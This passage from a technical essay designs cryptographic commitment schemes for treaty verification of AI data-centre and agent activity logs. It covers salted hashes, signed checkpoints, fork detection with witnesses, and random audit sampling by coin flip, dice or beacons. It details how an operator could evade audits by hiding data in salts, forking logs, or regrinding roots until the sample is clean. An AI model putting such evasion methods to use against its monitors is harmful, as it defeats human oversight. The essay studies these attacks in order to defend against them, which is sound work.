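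The standard is written for JSON text. *Selective Disclosure CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification from June, adapts the same approach to the binary format CBOR. It would suit agent loggers that already write their records in CBOR.

### Deriving, leaking and losing salts

With 32-byte salts, the 80 million field-level leaves in the earlier example need 2.6 gigabytes of salts a day. The operator can store them or compute them from a key when it needs them. A key derivation function (KDF) takes a secret key and a label and returns bytes that look random to anyone without the key:

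```
day key     = 32 random bytes, new every day
record key  = KDF(day key, entry number)
field salt  = KDF(record key, field name)
```

The function is one-way, so a field salt does not reveal the record key, and a record key does not reveal the day key. The operator can open one field by handing over its salt, or a whole record by handing over the 32-byte record key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar hierarchy for the encryption keys in their agent recorder. They derive a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. They acknowledge that anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a subpoena, can derive every event key in that batch. Derived salts have the same weakness. A leaked field salt exposes one field to guessing, a leaked record key exposes one record, and a leaked day key exposes the whole day. If the day keys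 were themselves derived from a master secret, leaking it would expose every day at once. The operator would gain almost nothing from that arrangement, since a year of independent day keys takes up only 12 kilobytes.

A leaked salt does less harm than a leaked encryption key because it reveals nothing unless the attacker also has the leaf's hash and can guess the record. SD-JWT requires the issuer to choose each salt independently of the others. Salts derived from a key don't strictly meet this requirement, since they only behave as if they were independent while the key stays secret.

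An operator that loses a salt still has the record but cannot prove that it committed to that record, because the operator, like the verifier, would need longer than the age of the universe to guess the salt. If it lost the day key, it could not open any entry for that day. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same problem for lost content, where the commitment proves that a log existed but nobody can recover what was in it. An agreement would have to treat a missing salt, like a missing record, as a failed challenge. Otherwise the operator could avoid opening a record by losing its salt. The operator will therefore want backups at several sites, although each copy adds to the risk of a leak. It could split each key into three parts, any two of which are enough to rebuild the key.

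Once the challenge period ends, the operator can destroy the salts, which makes the old hashes useless to a guesser. With derived salts, this means destroying every copy of the day key. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out about their own keys, deleting the key for a single event achieves nothing while the key it was derived from still exists, because the operator can compute it again.

### Two published designs

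Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a recorder that logs a hash of each event's content, but they do not mention a salt. They conclude that an auditor can check a log entry without learning anything about the content, which is true only if the auditor cannot guess it. The entry also shows the tool's name and the time in clear text, so the auditor has the easiest guessing task in the table above. Encrypting the stored content does not prevent this guessing, because the recorder hashes the content before encrypting it.

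Many events would be hard to guess even without a salt, because their content includes whatever the tool returned and hashes of the sources the agent had read. Short, routine events are at risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed five real coding sessions, in which 47 per cent of the events were shell commands and 18 per cent were file reads, and these events had fewer completed fields than the simulated ones. A random 32-byte salt in the content would prevent guessing and add about 6 per cent to the 512 bytes stored per event. Salts matter even more for Racioppi's commitments to individual tool-call arguments, because an argument can be as short as a date or an account number.

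Cankaya and colleagues examine the guessing attack on traffic hashed by their proposed network taps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a chatbot service may send each token to the user in its own packet, inside a standard wrapper of about 200 characters. If the tap hashes every packet separately and the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the verifier can read everything the model writes by looking up each packet's hash in a table of 200,000 hashes.

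Longer slices of traffic are harder to guess. At 200 trillion hashes a second, a single chip can try 5.2 × 10^20 inputs in a month. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this is enough to guess any sequence of up to 3.9 tokens. A thousand chips raise the limit only to 4.5. But real text is more predictable than random tokens. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, one chip can recover almost any slice shorter than seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

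A slice of ten tokens seems too short to prevent guessing. A good language model can often narrow the next token of routine prose or code to a handful of choices, which is far less than the 10 bits per token that a thousand equally likely choices would provide. At 3 bits per token, a ten-token slice has only about a billion likely versions, and a verifier that has recovered one slice can use it to predict the next. At the same rate, a slice of 100 one-token packets would have 2^300 likely versions, so it is much safer.

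Unpredictable metadata in the packets, such as a random response number, would also stop the attack by acting as a salt. But Cankaya and colleagues have good reason to want as little such metadata as possible.

### Salts as a hidden channel

A salt works because outsiders cannot predict it, which also makes it a good place to hide a message. Encrypted data look like random bytes, so a supposed salt could be 32 bytes of encrypted results from a forbidden experiment, sent to a site unknown to the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues list such random numbers, along with precise timestamps and chip temperatures, as data that an auditor cannot verify and that an agreement should limit in outgoing traffic.

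If all 80 million field salts left the data centre every day, they could carry 2.6 gigabytes a day, or about 0.24 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could hide far more, 40 megabits a second, in the ordinary outputs of 200,000 chips. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model through the salts would take more than a year, but a written description of a new training method would fit into a few hundred of them.

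The simplest defence is to keep the salts inside the monitored site with the records, so that only the root leaves each day. The operator could still try different salts until the root began with the bits it wanted. But each extra bit doubles the number of attempts, so a trillion attempts a day would let it choose only about 40 bits.

For random values that must cross the boundary, Cankaya and colleagues propose a coin-flip protocol. The operator's device and the verifier's device each pick a random number and commit to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bitwise, so that neither side controls the result. The taps would use these values to overwrite free fields in packet headers. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest the protocol for encryption keys, because the operator could otherwise choose keys that encode a message.

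Salts would need a modified version, because the verifier must not learn them. The operator could commit to its day key before the verifier supplies a random number, and then derive the day's salts from both. The operator could not steer the salts, because it would have fixed its key before seeing the random number, and the verifier could not compute them without the key. When the operator opened a record, the checker in the sealed evaluation environment would confirm that the salt was derived from the key and the random number. The operator could then freely choose only a 32-byte key each day, rather than 2.6 gigabytes of data. However, the day key would have to enter the sealed environment, and a leak there would expose the whole day's records to guessing. In the nuclear declarations of Philippe and colleagues, inspectors also contribute a random number, but it does not limit the host's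 choice of salts in this way.

### Secrecy over decades

The verifier can keep a hash for fifty years and attack it again with better computers or mathematics. The operator can renew the binding property of its commitments during that time, but it cannot take back a hash the verifier already has.

For a sound hash function with a 256-bit output, Philippe and colleagues estimate that brute force takes about 2^128 attempts to find a collision and 2^256 to find an input for a given hash. In 2019 they knew of no attack that recovered inputs from the hash functions recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. Older functions have typically lost their collision resistance first, as SHA-1 did, which threatens binding. A new method of finding collisions would not by itself let an operator rewrite old records, because the operator would have needed both versions before committing. To rewrite them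 now, it would have to find a second input for a hash already fixed, which is much harder. If doubts arise, Philippe and colleagues suggest making the commitments again with new hash functions. The checker would then have to compare a sample of records with both the old and new roots, because otherwise the operator could alter its log during the change.

Philippe and colleagues propose combining two hash functions, but the way they are combined affects both binding and hiding. If the operator publishes both hashes side by side, a forger has to find one pair of records that collides under both functions, so binding holds as long as either function is sound. Hiding is weaker, though, because a flaw in either function could expose the record. Combining the hashes into one by XOR protects the secret better but no longer guarantees binding. Preserving both properties requires the more elaborate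 combiners that Philippe and colleagues mention.

Longer salts are an easy precaution against future attacks on secrecy. A large quantum computer could reduce the search for a 128-bit salt from 2^128 steps to about 2^64, while a 256-bit salt would still require about 2^128. Longer salts would also help if somebody learned to invert the hash function. With a 128-bit salt, the true record is almost certainly the only candidate that fits the hash, so the attacker would identify it. With a random 512-bit salt, every candidate fits the hash with an enormous number of salts, so the attacker would learn practically nothing. Derived salts lose this advantage because only one day key fits all the salts that the operator has revealed. The operator must therefore choose between truly random salts, which protect old secrets best, and derived salts, which leave less room for hidden messages.

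Cryptographers expected a SHA-1 collision for many years before anyone produced one. An agreement should not rely on as much warning for SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) or its successor SHA-3, because AI-assisted cryptanalysis could shorten it considerably. Even a long warning would not protect leaf hashes that the verifier had already collected. It is therefore safest to hand over few of them, which is another reason to prefer the tree to a flat list.

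## Publishing the commitments

A root binds the operator only once someone else holds a copy. Until then, the operator can change a record, recompute the tree and produce a log that passes every check. A record therefore becomes fixed when the operator publishes the root that covers it, and the choice of recipients determines who can later prove what the log contained.

### The signed checkpoint

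The root travels in a short signed message called a checkpoint. For certificate logs, Laurie and colleagues have the log sign the time, the number of entries and the root. The log's identity travels in the same message, but the signature does not cover it. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft internet specification for logs that stay private, adds the size and root of the previous checkpoint and the longest gap allowed before the next one. A treaty checkpoint could combine these fields:

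```
log:              Site 4, agent activity
issued:           15 March, 12:00:00 UTC
entries:          498,212
root:             9f3c...
previous entries: 497,530
previous root:    71ab...
next due within:  60 seconds
signature:        (operator's key)
```

The signature prevents the operator from denying that it committed to the root and the verifier from forging one. Because the operator has declared an interval between checkpoints, a missing checkpoint is a visible breach. The verifier should sign a receipt for each checkpoint so that it cannot falsely claim that one never arrived.

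A checkpoint's timestamp matters most when the checkpoint passes through someone else's server. Sigsum's *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from a project that builds public logs, describes a slow-down attack in which the server keeps returning an old checkpoint or only occasionally provides a newer one. Each checkpoint is genuine, but the reader has seen only a, b and c when the log has reached f. Laurie and colleagues require a log with no new entries to sign the same root again with a new time, so readers can tell whether the log has no new entries or its checkpoints are being delayed.

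### How often to publish

Mih uses the term "backdating window" for the time during which an operator can still insert or alter a record unnoticed. It equals the declared interval plus the time the recipient takes to confirm. In the earlier example of the 64-chip job, the job ended at 05:40 and the operator published at midnight, so the window was 18 hours and 20 minutes. If the operator heard that afternoon that an employee had talked to inspectors, it could still replace the record, which a checkpoint every minute would have prevented.

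Publishing commitments at short intervals does not stop a suspect from logging a lie prepared in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their agent recorder for a machine that logs accurately until an attacker takes it over, so everything committed before the takeover is trustworthy. Under a treaty, the suspect controls the machine from the first day and can log a false record immediately. Frequent checkpoints only force the suspect to settle on a false version before it knows what the verifier will ask about. A one-minute interval seems short enough for that, and shortening it to a second would add little.

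Computing the roots takes little time. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that logs policy decisions about AI requests. The prototype built and signed a tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. Making each record survive a crash slowed it far more, because the software had to wait for the disk to confirm every record. Throughput fell from about 27,000 records a second to about 240. That is still 20 million a day, enough for the 10 million agent actions in the earlier example if they don't arrive in large bursts. An agreement should require the software to wait for this confirmation, because otherwise an operator could blame a crash for every missing record.

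Frequent publication may not help if each leaf covers a whole transcript. An agent that runs for ten hours then has no leaf until it finishes, so the operator can rewrite the first nine hours however often it publishes. With the nested tree, the operator could log the current root of each unfinished transcript at every checkpoint, which would commit the operator to the actions recorded so far.

### Proving that the log only grew

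Each new checkpoint must extend the previous one without changing it. The operator shows this with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes from which the verifier can rebuild both the old root and the new one. Suppose the operator published a root after six records of the eight-record log above, and another after all eight. The proof consists of N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8:

```
old root = H(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-6)
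N5-8     = H(0x01 || N5-6 || N7-8)
new root = H(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-8)
```

If the operator had altered r2 between the two checkpoints, N1-4 would have changed, and no single value for it would give both published roots. Laurie and colleagues limit the proof to one more hash than the tree has levels, which is at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes, for a billion records. A proof can include the hashes of single leaves, which is another reason to salt every record. In the standard's example, a proof from three entries to seven includes two leaf hashes.

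Bindschaedler and colleagues link their trees differently. They close a tree after a fixed number of events and hash its root together with the previous result:

```
R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t-1))
```

M(t) is the root of the new tree and R(t) is the published value. Deleting a whole tree breaks the link to the next one. The two methods combine well for a treaty log. The operator could let each day's tree grow, prove consistency from minute to minute, and chain each day's final root to the next.

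### Different logs for different verifiers

Consistency proofs cannot reveal that the operator keeps two logs, which is called a fork or a split view. Suppose two states verify the same data centre. One watches its power supply by satellite, and the other has an informant on the staff. The operator could give each state a log that is false only about what that state cannot see. Both logs would be append-only and pass every check.

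Certificate logs have the same weakness. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, points out that a reader's consistency check compares the log only with what it showed that reader earlier. Laurie and colleagues concede that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party, and users still do so in practice. None of the browsers Treitz examined checks for itself that a certificate is in the log, although Chrome sends a random sample from some of its users to Google for checking.

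An operator that forks the log has to maintain the fork forever. As McMillion (2026) explains in *Key Transparency Architecture*, a reader who has accepted one branch will reject everything from the other, so a single comparison of the two branches at any later date exposes the fork. The two conflicting signatures then prove to anyone that the operator forked the log.

The easiest remedy is for the verifiers to compare roots directly, though this is hard for the millions of users of a messaging service. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) show in *Fortress* that if users compare roots through the server they are auditing, the server can tamper with the messages, and that signatures prevent this only while users hold each other's genuine keys. Governments can exchange keys in person and read out the 64-character root over their own lines. McMillion adds that the comparisons must connect everyone,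 since otherwise the operator can show a different log to each group that doesn't talk to the others. Four calls are enough to connect five verifying states.

Comparing checkpoints shows that a log has forked, but not what the fork hides. In Treitz's formal model, comparing roots identified the dishonest log but could not establish whether anyone had issued a false certificate. An agreement should therefore treat two conflicting checkpoints as a violation, even without proof of what was hidden.

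A single verifier has no one to compare roots with. The main risk is then that the sealed evaluation environment checks an opened record against a root the operator supplies at the time of opening. The environment must instead use the root the verifier received when the commitment was published.

**Independent witnesses** are outside parties that countersign checkpoints. Each one remembers the last checkpoint it accepted, checks the consistency proof between that checkpoint and the new one, and refuses to sign if the two are inconsistent. Witnesses see no records, so a neutral state's standards institute could serve as one and would learn only the log's size and timing. Mih stresses that a witness run by the log's own producer counts only as a replica.

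The specification *tlog cosignature* has readers demand signatures from a quorum of witnesses, and McMillion requires a majority. A larger quorum makes it harder to get two conflicting logs signed, because any two groups of q witnesses, drawn from n, share at least 2q − n members. With five witnesses and a quorum of two, the operator can have two honest witnesses sign one log and two others sign the second. With a quorum of three, at least one witness would have to cheat by signing both. With a quorum of four, three would have to cheat, but any two witnesses could stall the process by going offline.

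A **timestamping authority** signs a hash and the current time. The signature proves that a root existed by a certain date, which rules out backdating. But the authority does not check whether one root extends another, so it would stamp both branches of a fork.

A **public blockchain** gives everyone the same list of roots in the same order. If an operator posts two roots for one period, Bindschaedler and colleagues count the earlier one as valid and the later one as evidence of misconduct. They find that a blockchain is the only option that works when the disputing parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. That advantage matters little in a treaty, where the parties negotiate everything beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that simpler methods may be better for two parties with an agreed auditor.

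| Remedy | What it establishes | What the verifiers rely on | Drawback in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | All verifiers hold the same root | Contact among all verifiers | No use to a lone verifier |
| Witnesses | The log has one history, and each root existed by a given time | Too few dishonest witnesses to sign two logs | The parties must agree on the witnesses |
| Timestamping authority | Each root existed by a given time | The authority's honesty | Forks go unnoticed |
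| Public blockchain | One public sequence of roots | The chain staying available and unaltered | The whole world sees the checkpoints |

It seems best to send the commitments directly to every verifier, with three or more witnesses in states that both sides accept. A blockchain could be an additional archive.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues published the Agent Flight Recorder in September 2026. It is the only agent logger described so far that comes with tests of publication to an outside record. *Right to History* produces signed roots in a format suitable for publication, but it does not yet send them to anyone outside, a step that would expose forks.

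The recorder sits between the agent and its tools. After every 100 tool calls, it closes a tree and sends the chained root to a small program on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions, each adding one layer to the one before. Their simulated agents made up to 10,000 calls of eight kinds, such as file reads, database queries and requests for approval, and about 15 per cent of the calls ran at the same time as others. They repeated the timing tests 30 times on one Apple computer. For the tampering tests, they edited, deleted or reordered records at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and created forks at ten positions.

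| Version | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With structured records | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain publication | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

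Recording an event took roughly 48 microseconds. A plain log accounted for 20 of those, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a tree and signing a blockchain transaction, which it could do in the background.

The detection rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The hash chain missed changes at one position in ten, the last record, because no later record held its hash. The simulated attacker evidently changed a record and left the later hashes alone. An operator that owns the machine would recompute the whole chain and every tree, and without outside publication nobody would notice. Only the last row of the table is relevant to a treaty. Mathematically, any sound hash function should achieve that row's 100 per cent detection rate, so the test mainly confirms that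 the software works.

To estimate costs, Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 transactions to a test version of Base, a network that handles transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. They measured the computation each transaction used and multiplied it by assumed fees. By their estimate, publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a network like Base and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The cost depends on the number of roots published, however many events each root covers. At the same rates, a data centre that published one root a minute would pay $3.30 a day on the cheaper network, or about $9,900 on Ethereum.

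Bindschaedler and colleagues also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search for guardrail checks returned 79 events, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only that one. The same fields would help a checker judge an opened transcript quickly. But the researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared the results only with those from a plain log.

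The five real coding sessions contained only 38 events, none involving an approval or one agent delegating work to another. The team ran no comparison with witnesses or timestamping authorities. They note that an operator could deliberately delay publication, so someone has to watch for late roots. In a treaty, the verifier would do this anyway.

### What the checkpoints reveal

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, suggested in a LessWrong thread that begins with *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills* that AI companies could publish hashes of their agents' trajectories almost as they happen. If an incident occurred later, a company could show that it had not made up its account afterwards. Adler did not go as far as recommending this, partly because the hashes might reveal other information.

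A reader replied that the commitments would reveal only how many trajectories the company was running, but Adler thought that was already a lot. The totals show how much AI labour a company uses and how fast that is growing. The pattern over the day shows how much the agents depend on people, because the count dips when staff go offline. A rival government would want to know both. If a laboratory's count fell by 60 per cent every night in January but by only 10 per cent in June, its agents had probably learned by then to work without supervision.

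Checkpoints reveal the same facts if their size is visible or their timing depends on the workload. The Agent Flight Recorder publishes after every hundred events, so anyone watching the blockchain could work out how busy the agents are by counting transactions.

To hide the log's size, the reader proposed publishing one opaque commitment every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. The company would later open entries with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. An ordinary inclusion proof would give information about the size. For example, a proof containing 20 hashes shows that the log has more than 524,288 entries.

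Publishing at a fixed interval is a good idea, but 50 milliseconds is needlessly fast. That interval produces 1,728,000 commitments a day, or 55 megabytes of hashes, which is more than the 32 megabytes needed to send the hash of every record in a million-record log. A signal in optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to get from Beijing to Washington, so each commitment would still be in transit when the next one was sent. Witnesses are slower still; in the mailing-list discussion *Witnessing for high-traffic log*, participants considered response times of about 1 or 10 seconds.

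At one commitment a minute, the operator can hide the hourly pattern without zero-knowledge proofs by hashing the size and root together with a fresh salt:

```
opaque commitment = H(0x02 || fresh salt || entries || root)
```

Each commitment uses a fresh salt, so its value changes even when the log has not. At midnight the operator publishes an ordinary checkpoint with the day's total. If someone disputes a record from 05:40, the operator opens the 05:41 commitment inside the sealed evaluation environment and proves that the midnight tree extends the tree committed to at 05:41. Witnesses cannot check whether each opaque commitment extends the one before, so during the day they would only timestamp them.

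### Dummy records and later sampling

Daily totals still show growth and quiet weekends. The operator cannot withhold them, because a verifier needs to know how many entries exist before it can pick one at random. The operator can instead pad the log with dummy records so that the total is always the same. Mih allows padding but does not define a method.

Suppose a data centre logs a million records a day and never more than 80,000 in an hour. If it pads every hour to 80,000 entries, each day has 1.92 million entries, of which 48 per cent are dummies. The dummies' hashes take up 29 megabytes a day.

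The dummies need to be scattered among the real records. If they were all at the end of each hour, a verifier could open an entry in the middle of the hour, see whether it was real, and keep halving the range, which would give the exact number of real records in seventeen challenges. To scatter the dummies, the operator can divide the hour into 80,000 slots of 45 milliseconds. In each slot, the logger writes the next waiting record, or a dummy if none is waiting, so the real records stay in order. Records from a sudden burst would have to queue, which lengthens the backdating window slightly. When the data centre outgrows its slots, the operator could double their number, so that outsiders would see growth only in coarse steps.

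Dummies must look like real records to outsiders. Perrin (2015), in *Another Take At Public Key Distribution*, quotes this condition from a proposal to hide how many users a messaging service has. Dummies therefore can't be marked in a manifest, and random challenges will hit some of them. In the example, a quota of 1,000 challenges would open only about 520 real records, and the verifier would need about 1,920 challenges to open 1,000. If a share d of the entries are dummies, the quota must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − d) to keep the same number of real openings.

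If the parties instead agreed that dummies don't count towards the quota, the verifier would learn which opened entries were dummies and could estimate the real workload from their share. A thousand random openings would usually give an estimate within 60,000 of the true figure of one million. Openings collected over several months would also reveal the daily rhythm that the dummies had hidden, since most dummies fall in the quiet hours.

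The sealed evaluation environment can prevent this by returning "no violation" for both dummies and permitted jobs. This keeps the operator's workload secret, but the verifier then needs the larger quota. That is probably the better trade-off, because opening a dummy reveals no secrets and burdens the operator very little.

Dummies also give the verifier less to check. If an operator records a forbidden job as a payroll job, the false record includes a time and a set of chips, which the verifier can compare with other evidence. A dummy includes neither, so an operator that writes one in place of a forbidden job has in effect left the job out of the log.

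## Who picks the entries to be opened

The operator opens only a small share of the log, so the result depends heavily on who picks the entries. The operator, the verifier or a third party could pick them, or they could be drawn at random.

If the operator picks the entries, it can settle a question quickly and expose little, because it knows its own records. For example, if a jump in the site's power draw worries the verifier, the operator can open the job that caused it. But entries the operator chose are no evidence that the rest of the log is clean. If a log of a million jobs contained 10,000 forbidden ones, the operator could open 990,000 entries without revealing a forbidden job. *Peel and Vote* (Nolan, Vazirinejad et al., 2026) makes a similar objection to VAULT, an earlier design for election audits, because the public has to trust the election authority to sample the ballots honestly.

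A verifier that picks the entries can follow leads. If an informant reports a forbidden experiment at 02:10 on 14 March, the verifier can challenge the jobs that were running then, whereas 300 random challenges among a million entries would have only a 0.03 per cent chance of including any particular one. But a verifier that also wants the operator's secrets, as Cankaya assumes, could challenge the entries most likely to contain them. The sealed evaluation environment limits the damage, but a verifier that found a way to get data out of it could choose the most valuable records to open there. The operator also learns from each targeted challenge what the verifier suspects and perhaps who told it.

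If entries are picked at random, the operator cannot prepare for the draw and the verifier cannot use it to hunt for secrets. A random sample with no violations is also evidence about the entries that stay closed. But a random draw does not take leads into account, and it gives a one-second query the same odds as a month of training. The parties could weight the draw by chip-hours. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011), a design for election audits, gives every ballot equal odds because unequal odds, though sometimes more efficient, are harder to carry out and to explain to the public. Two governments could handle the mathematics, but they would have to rely on chip-hours reported by the operator, which could understate them for the jobs it wants to hide.

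A third party, such as an international inspectorate, could receive the verifier's intelligence and the operator's explanations in confidence and use both to pick entries. Both states would have to trust the inspectorate completely, and each would suspect the other of recruiting the inspectorate's staff or reading its email. If the inspectorate steered challenges away from certain jobs, neither state could detect this from the hashes. It is safer to give outsiders a task that everyone can check, such as witnessing a random draw.

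### Why the choice comes after the commitment

If the operator knew in advance that the verifier would challenge entry 612,407, it could put a real payroll job there and the forbidden experiment somewhere else. The operator must therefore deliver the root before anyone picks the entries to open. The choice must also be unpredictable, because a rule such as "every thousandth entry" would let the operator work out in advance which entries will be opened.

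A random draw usually starts from one random number, the seed, which a hash function expands into as many entry numbers as the parties need:

```
draw 1 = H(seed || 1) mod N
draw 2 = H(seed || 2) mod N
```

N is the number of entries in the log, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N, a number from 0 to N − 1. If a number comes up twice, the parties skip the repeat and draw again. Anyone who has the seed can recompute the list, so the two sides only need to agree on where the seed comes from. The operator must commit to N along with the root, because otherwise it could add a dummy record after seeing the seed, which would change N and nearly every draw.

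### Drawing the sample from the root

Using the root itself as the seed is flawed because the operator sees the root first and can discard it. The root otherwise seems convenient, since both sides hold it, nobody can compute it until the log is complete, and using it takes no further messages.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the records are forbidden and the rule requires 300 draws. Each draw misses the forbidden records with probability 0.99, so the sample is clean with probability 0.99^300, or 0.049. If the sample contains a forbidden record, the operator changes the salt of any one record, which changes the root and gives a new sample. On average the operator needs about 20 tries (1/0.049), which a laptop can make in well under a second. The operator then publishes the root that gave a clean sample, and the log passes every check.

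Taking away the operator's control over salts would not help much, because the operator could get a new root just as easily by swapping two records, rewording a dummy or starting a job a second later.

A larger sample helps because each extra draw lowers the chance that the sample contains no forbidden records. In a log of a million entries, a failed try takes the operator only about 120 hashes, 21 for the new root and about 100 for the draws before the first forbidden record appears. The last column below assumes a million Bitcoin-mining machines, each computing 200 trillion hashes a second.

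| Entries drawn | Chance that one try gives a clean sample | Average number of tries | Time with a million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.9% | 20 | Under a second |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | Under a second |
| 3,000 | 8 × 10^-14 | 1.2 × 10^13 | Under a second |
| 5,500 | 10^-24 | 10^24 | 7 days |
| 9,000 | 5 × 10^-40 | 2 × 10^39 | 37 trillion years |

With 9,000 draws, the method is safe against an operator if 1 per cent of the operator's records are forbidden. If only 0.1 per cent were forbidden, the method would need about 90,000 draws.

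Outside randomness requires far less work. If the seed also depends on a value that nobody could know when the operator delivered the root, the operator gets a single try, and its chance of a clean sample with 300 draws stays at 4.9 per cent. This only works if the parties never generate a second seed. An operator that could get one new seed by reporting a technical fault would raise its chance to 9.6 per cent, and with ten seeds in all it would reach 40 per cent. Benaloh and colleagues therefore insist that election officials select the seed only once.

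### Dice in election audits

Some American states already draw samples this way. After each statewide election in Colorado, auditors compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machines' records of them. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) requires counties to upload their vote records and a list of where each batch of ballots is stored, along with a hash of each file, by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting where randomly chosen members of the public roll a ten-sided die until they have a seed of at least 20 digits. Software expands the seed with SHA-256 to choose the ballots, and the state publishes the list before midnight.

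At the first of these Colorado audits, in 2017, officials had one hat full of the names of people in the room and another full of dice, according to KUNC's *Colorado launches first in the nation post election audits* (2017). In 2025, the counties counted until 14 November and the state rolled the dice on 17 November. Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) lists each roll and the resulting number, 54023377576816319259. Anyone can enter that number into the state's open-source software to check the selection.

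Georgia also uses 20 dice. In May 2026 the state opened the dice roll to the public, and twenty participants rolled one die each (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). For November's audits, randomly picked state employees rolled the dice, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

Rival states would each worry that the other had loaded the dice. A simple remedy is for each delegation to roll its own die under a cup. They lift the cups together, add the two numbers and keep the last digit. The digit is random as long as at least one die is fair.

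Colorado's counties give the state the vote records as well as the hashes, so the state's procedure is a precedent for drawing the sample but not for keeping the records secret. SOBA, by Benaloh and colleagues, is closer to an activity log. Officials publish every vote with a salted hash of its ballot's number, and reveal the salts only for the ballots in the sample. SOBA allows the seed for the random draw to come from dice or from numbers contributed by officials and observers. If people announced their numbers one after another, the last person could choose a number that produced a convenient seed.

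### Flipping a coin at a distance

Delegations cannot meet for every draw, but they can produce a seed remotely. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) introduces the problem with a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then rely on Alice to report the result of her flip.

In the usual solution, Alice picks a random number a and sends Bob a commitment to it, such as a salted hash. Bob replies with a random number b. Alice then reveals a and the salt, Bob checks them against the hash, and both compute the result:

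```
seed = a XOR b
```

XOR compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Bob cannot choose b based on a because the commitment hides a, and Alice cannot change a after seeing b because the commitment binds her. The seed is therefore random if at least one of them is honest. For a single coin, *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) shows that Bob can shift the odds by at most half his advantage in telling a commitment to 0 from a commitment to 1, and Alice by at most half her advantage in breaking the binding property.

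These limits do not cover a participant who quits partway through. Alice learns the result before Bob does, and if she dislikes it, she can refuse to reveal a and blame a crash. *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping* (Laur, 2008) therefore proves the basic guarantee only for participants who do not stop early. If Alice wants heads, she can refuse whenever the result is tails. If Bob then tosses a coin himself, she will get heads three times in four overall.

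No protocol can fully prevent this. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) recounts the cryptographer Richard Cleve's proof that in any two-party coin flip with r rounds of messages, a cheating party can bias the result by an amount proportional to 1/r. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) describes a version of Cleve's attack in which the cheating party sends only correct messages and cheats only by choosing when to quit. Many protocols settle for a weaker standard called security with abort. *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) explains that under this standard, the remaining parties need not produce any result after someone quits. In an audit, a guilty operator could therefore quit to prevent a sample from being chosen.

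A treaty can solve the problem by giving the verifier Alice's role. The verifier commits first, the operator replies with its number, and the verifier reveals last. The operator sends its number before it can know which entries will be opened, so it cannot refuse selectively. If it sends no number, it has refused the whole audit, and the treaty should treat that as a violation. A verifier that dislikes the sample can refuse to reveal its number, but it then forfeits that round of challenges. If the operator revealed last instead, every crash on its side would look like an attempt to hide something.

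The coin-flip devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose for their network taps could also supply seeds for sampling.

### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. NIST has run one that publishes 512 bits every minute. The parties could agree that the seed for March will be the hash of March's final root and the beacon's value at noon on 2 April. They don't need to exchange messages to produce the seed, so none of them can block it by refusing to send one, and anyone can check the seed years later.

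However, a randomness beacon's owner may know a value before publishing it. China would not accept a NIST value for auditing American data centres, because an American operator that knew the value in advance could arrange its log around it. Combining an American beacon with a Chinese one helps only if each owner first publishes a hash of its value. Otherwise, whichever owner publishes second can choose its value after seeing the first. This is another coin flip, and either side may refuse to reveal its value.

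A group can run a beacon jointly. In systems such as drand, each member holds part of a secret key, and any sufficiently large subset can produce the next value. Suppose the United States, China and three states acceptable to both each hold a part, and any three parts are enough. Two members acting together can neither predict the value nor block it. This is consistent with Cleve's result, which covers larger groups only when the honest members are not a majority. The remaining risk is that three members collude and secretly compute every future value.

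A jointly run beacon would suit an agreement among many states. For two states, a coin flip seems better for routine draws, with dice as a backup because they don't require trusting anyone's software.

### What a manifest adds

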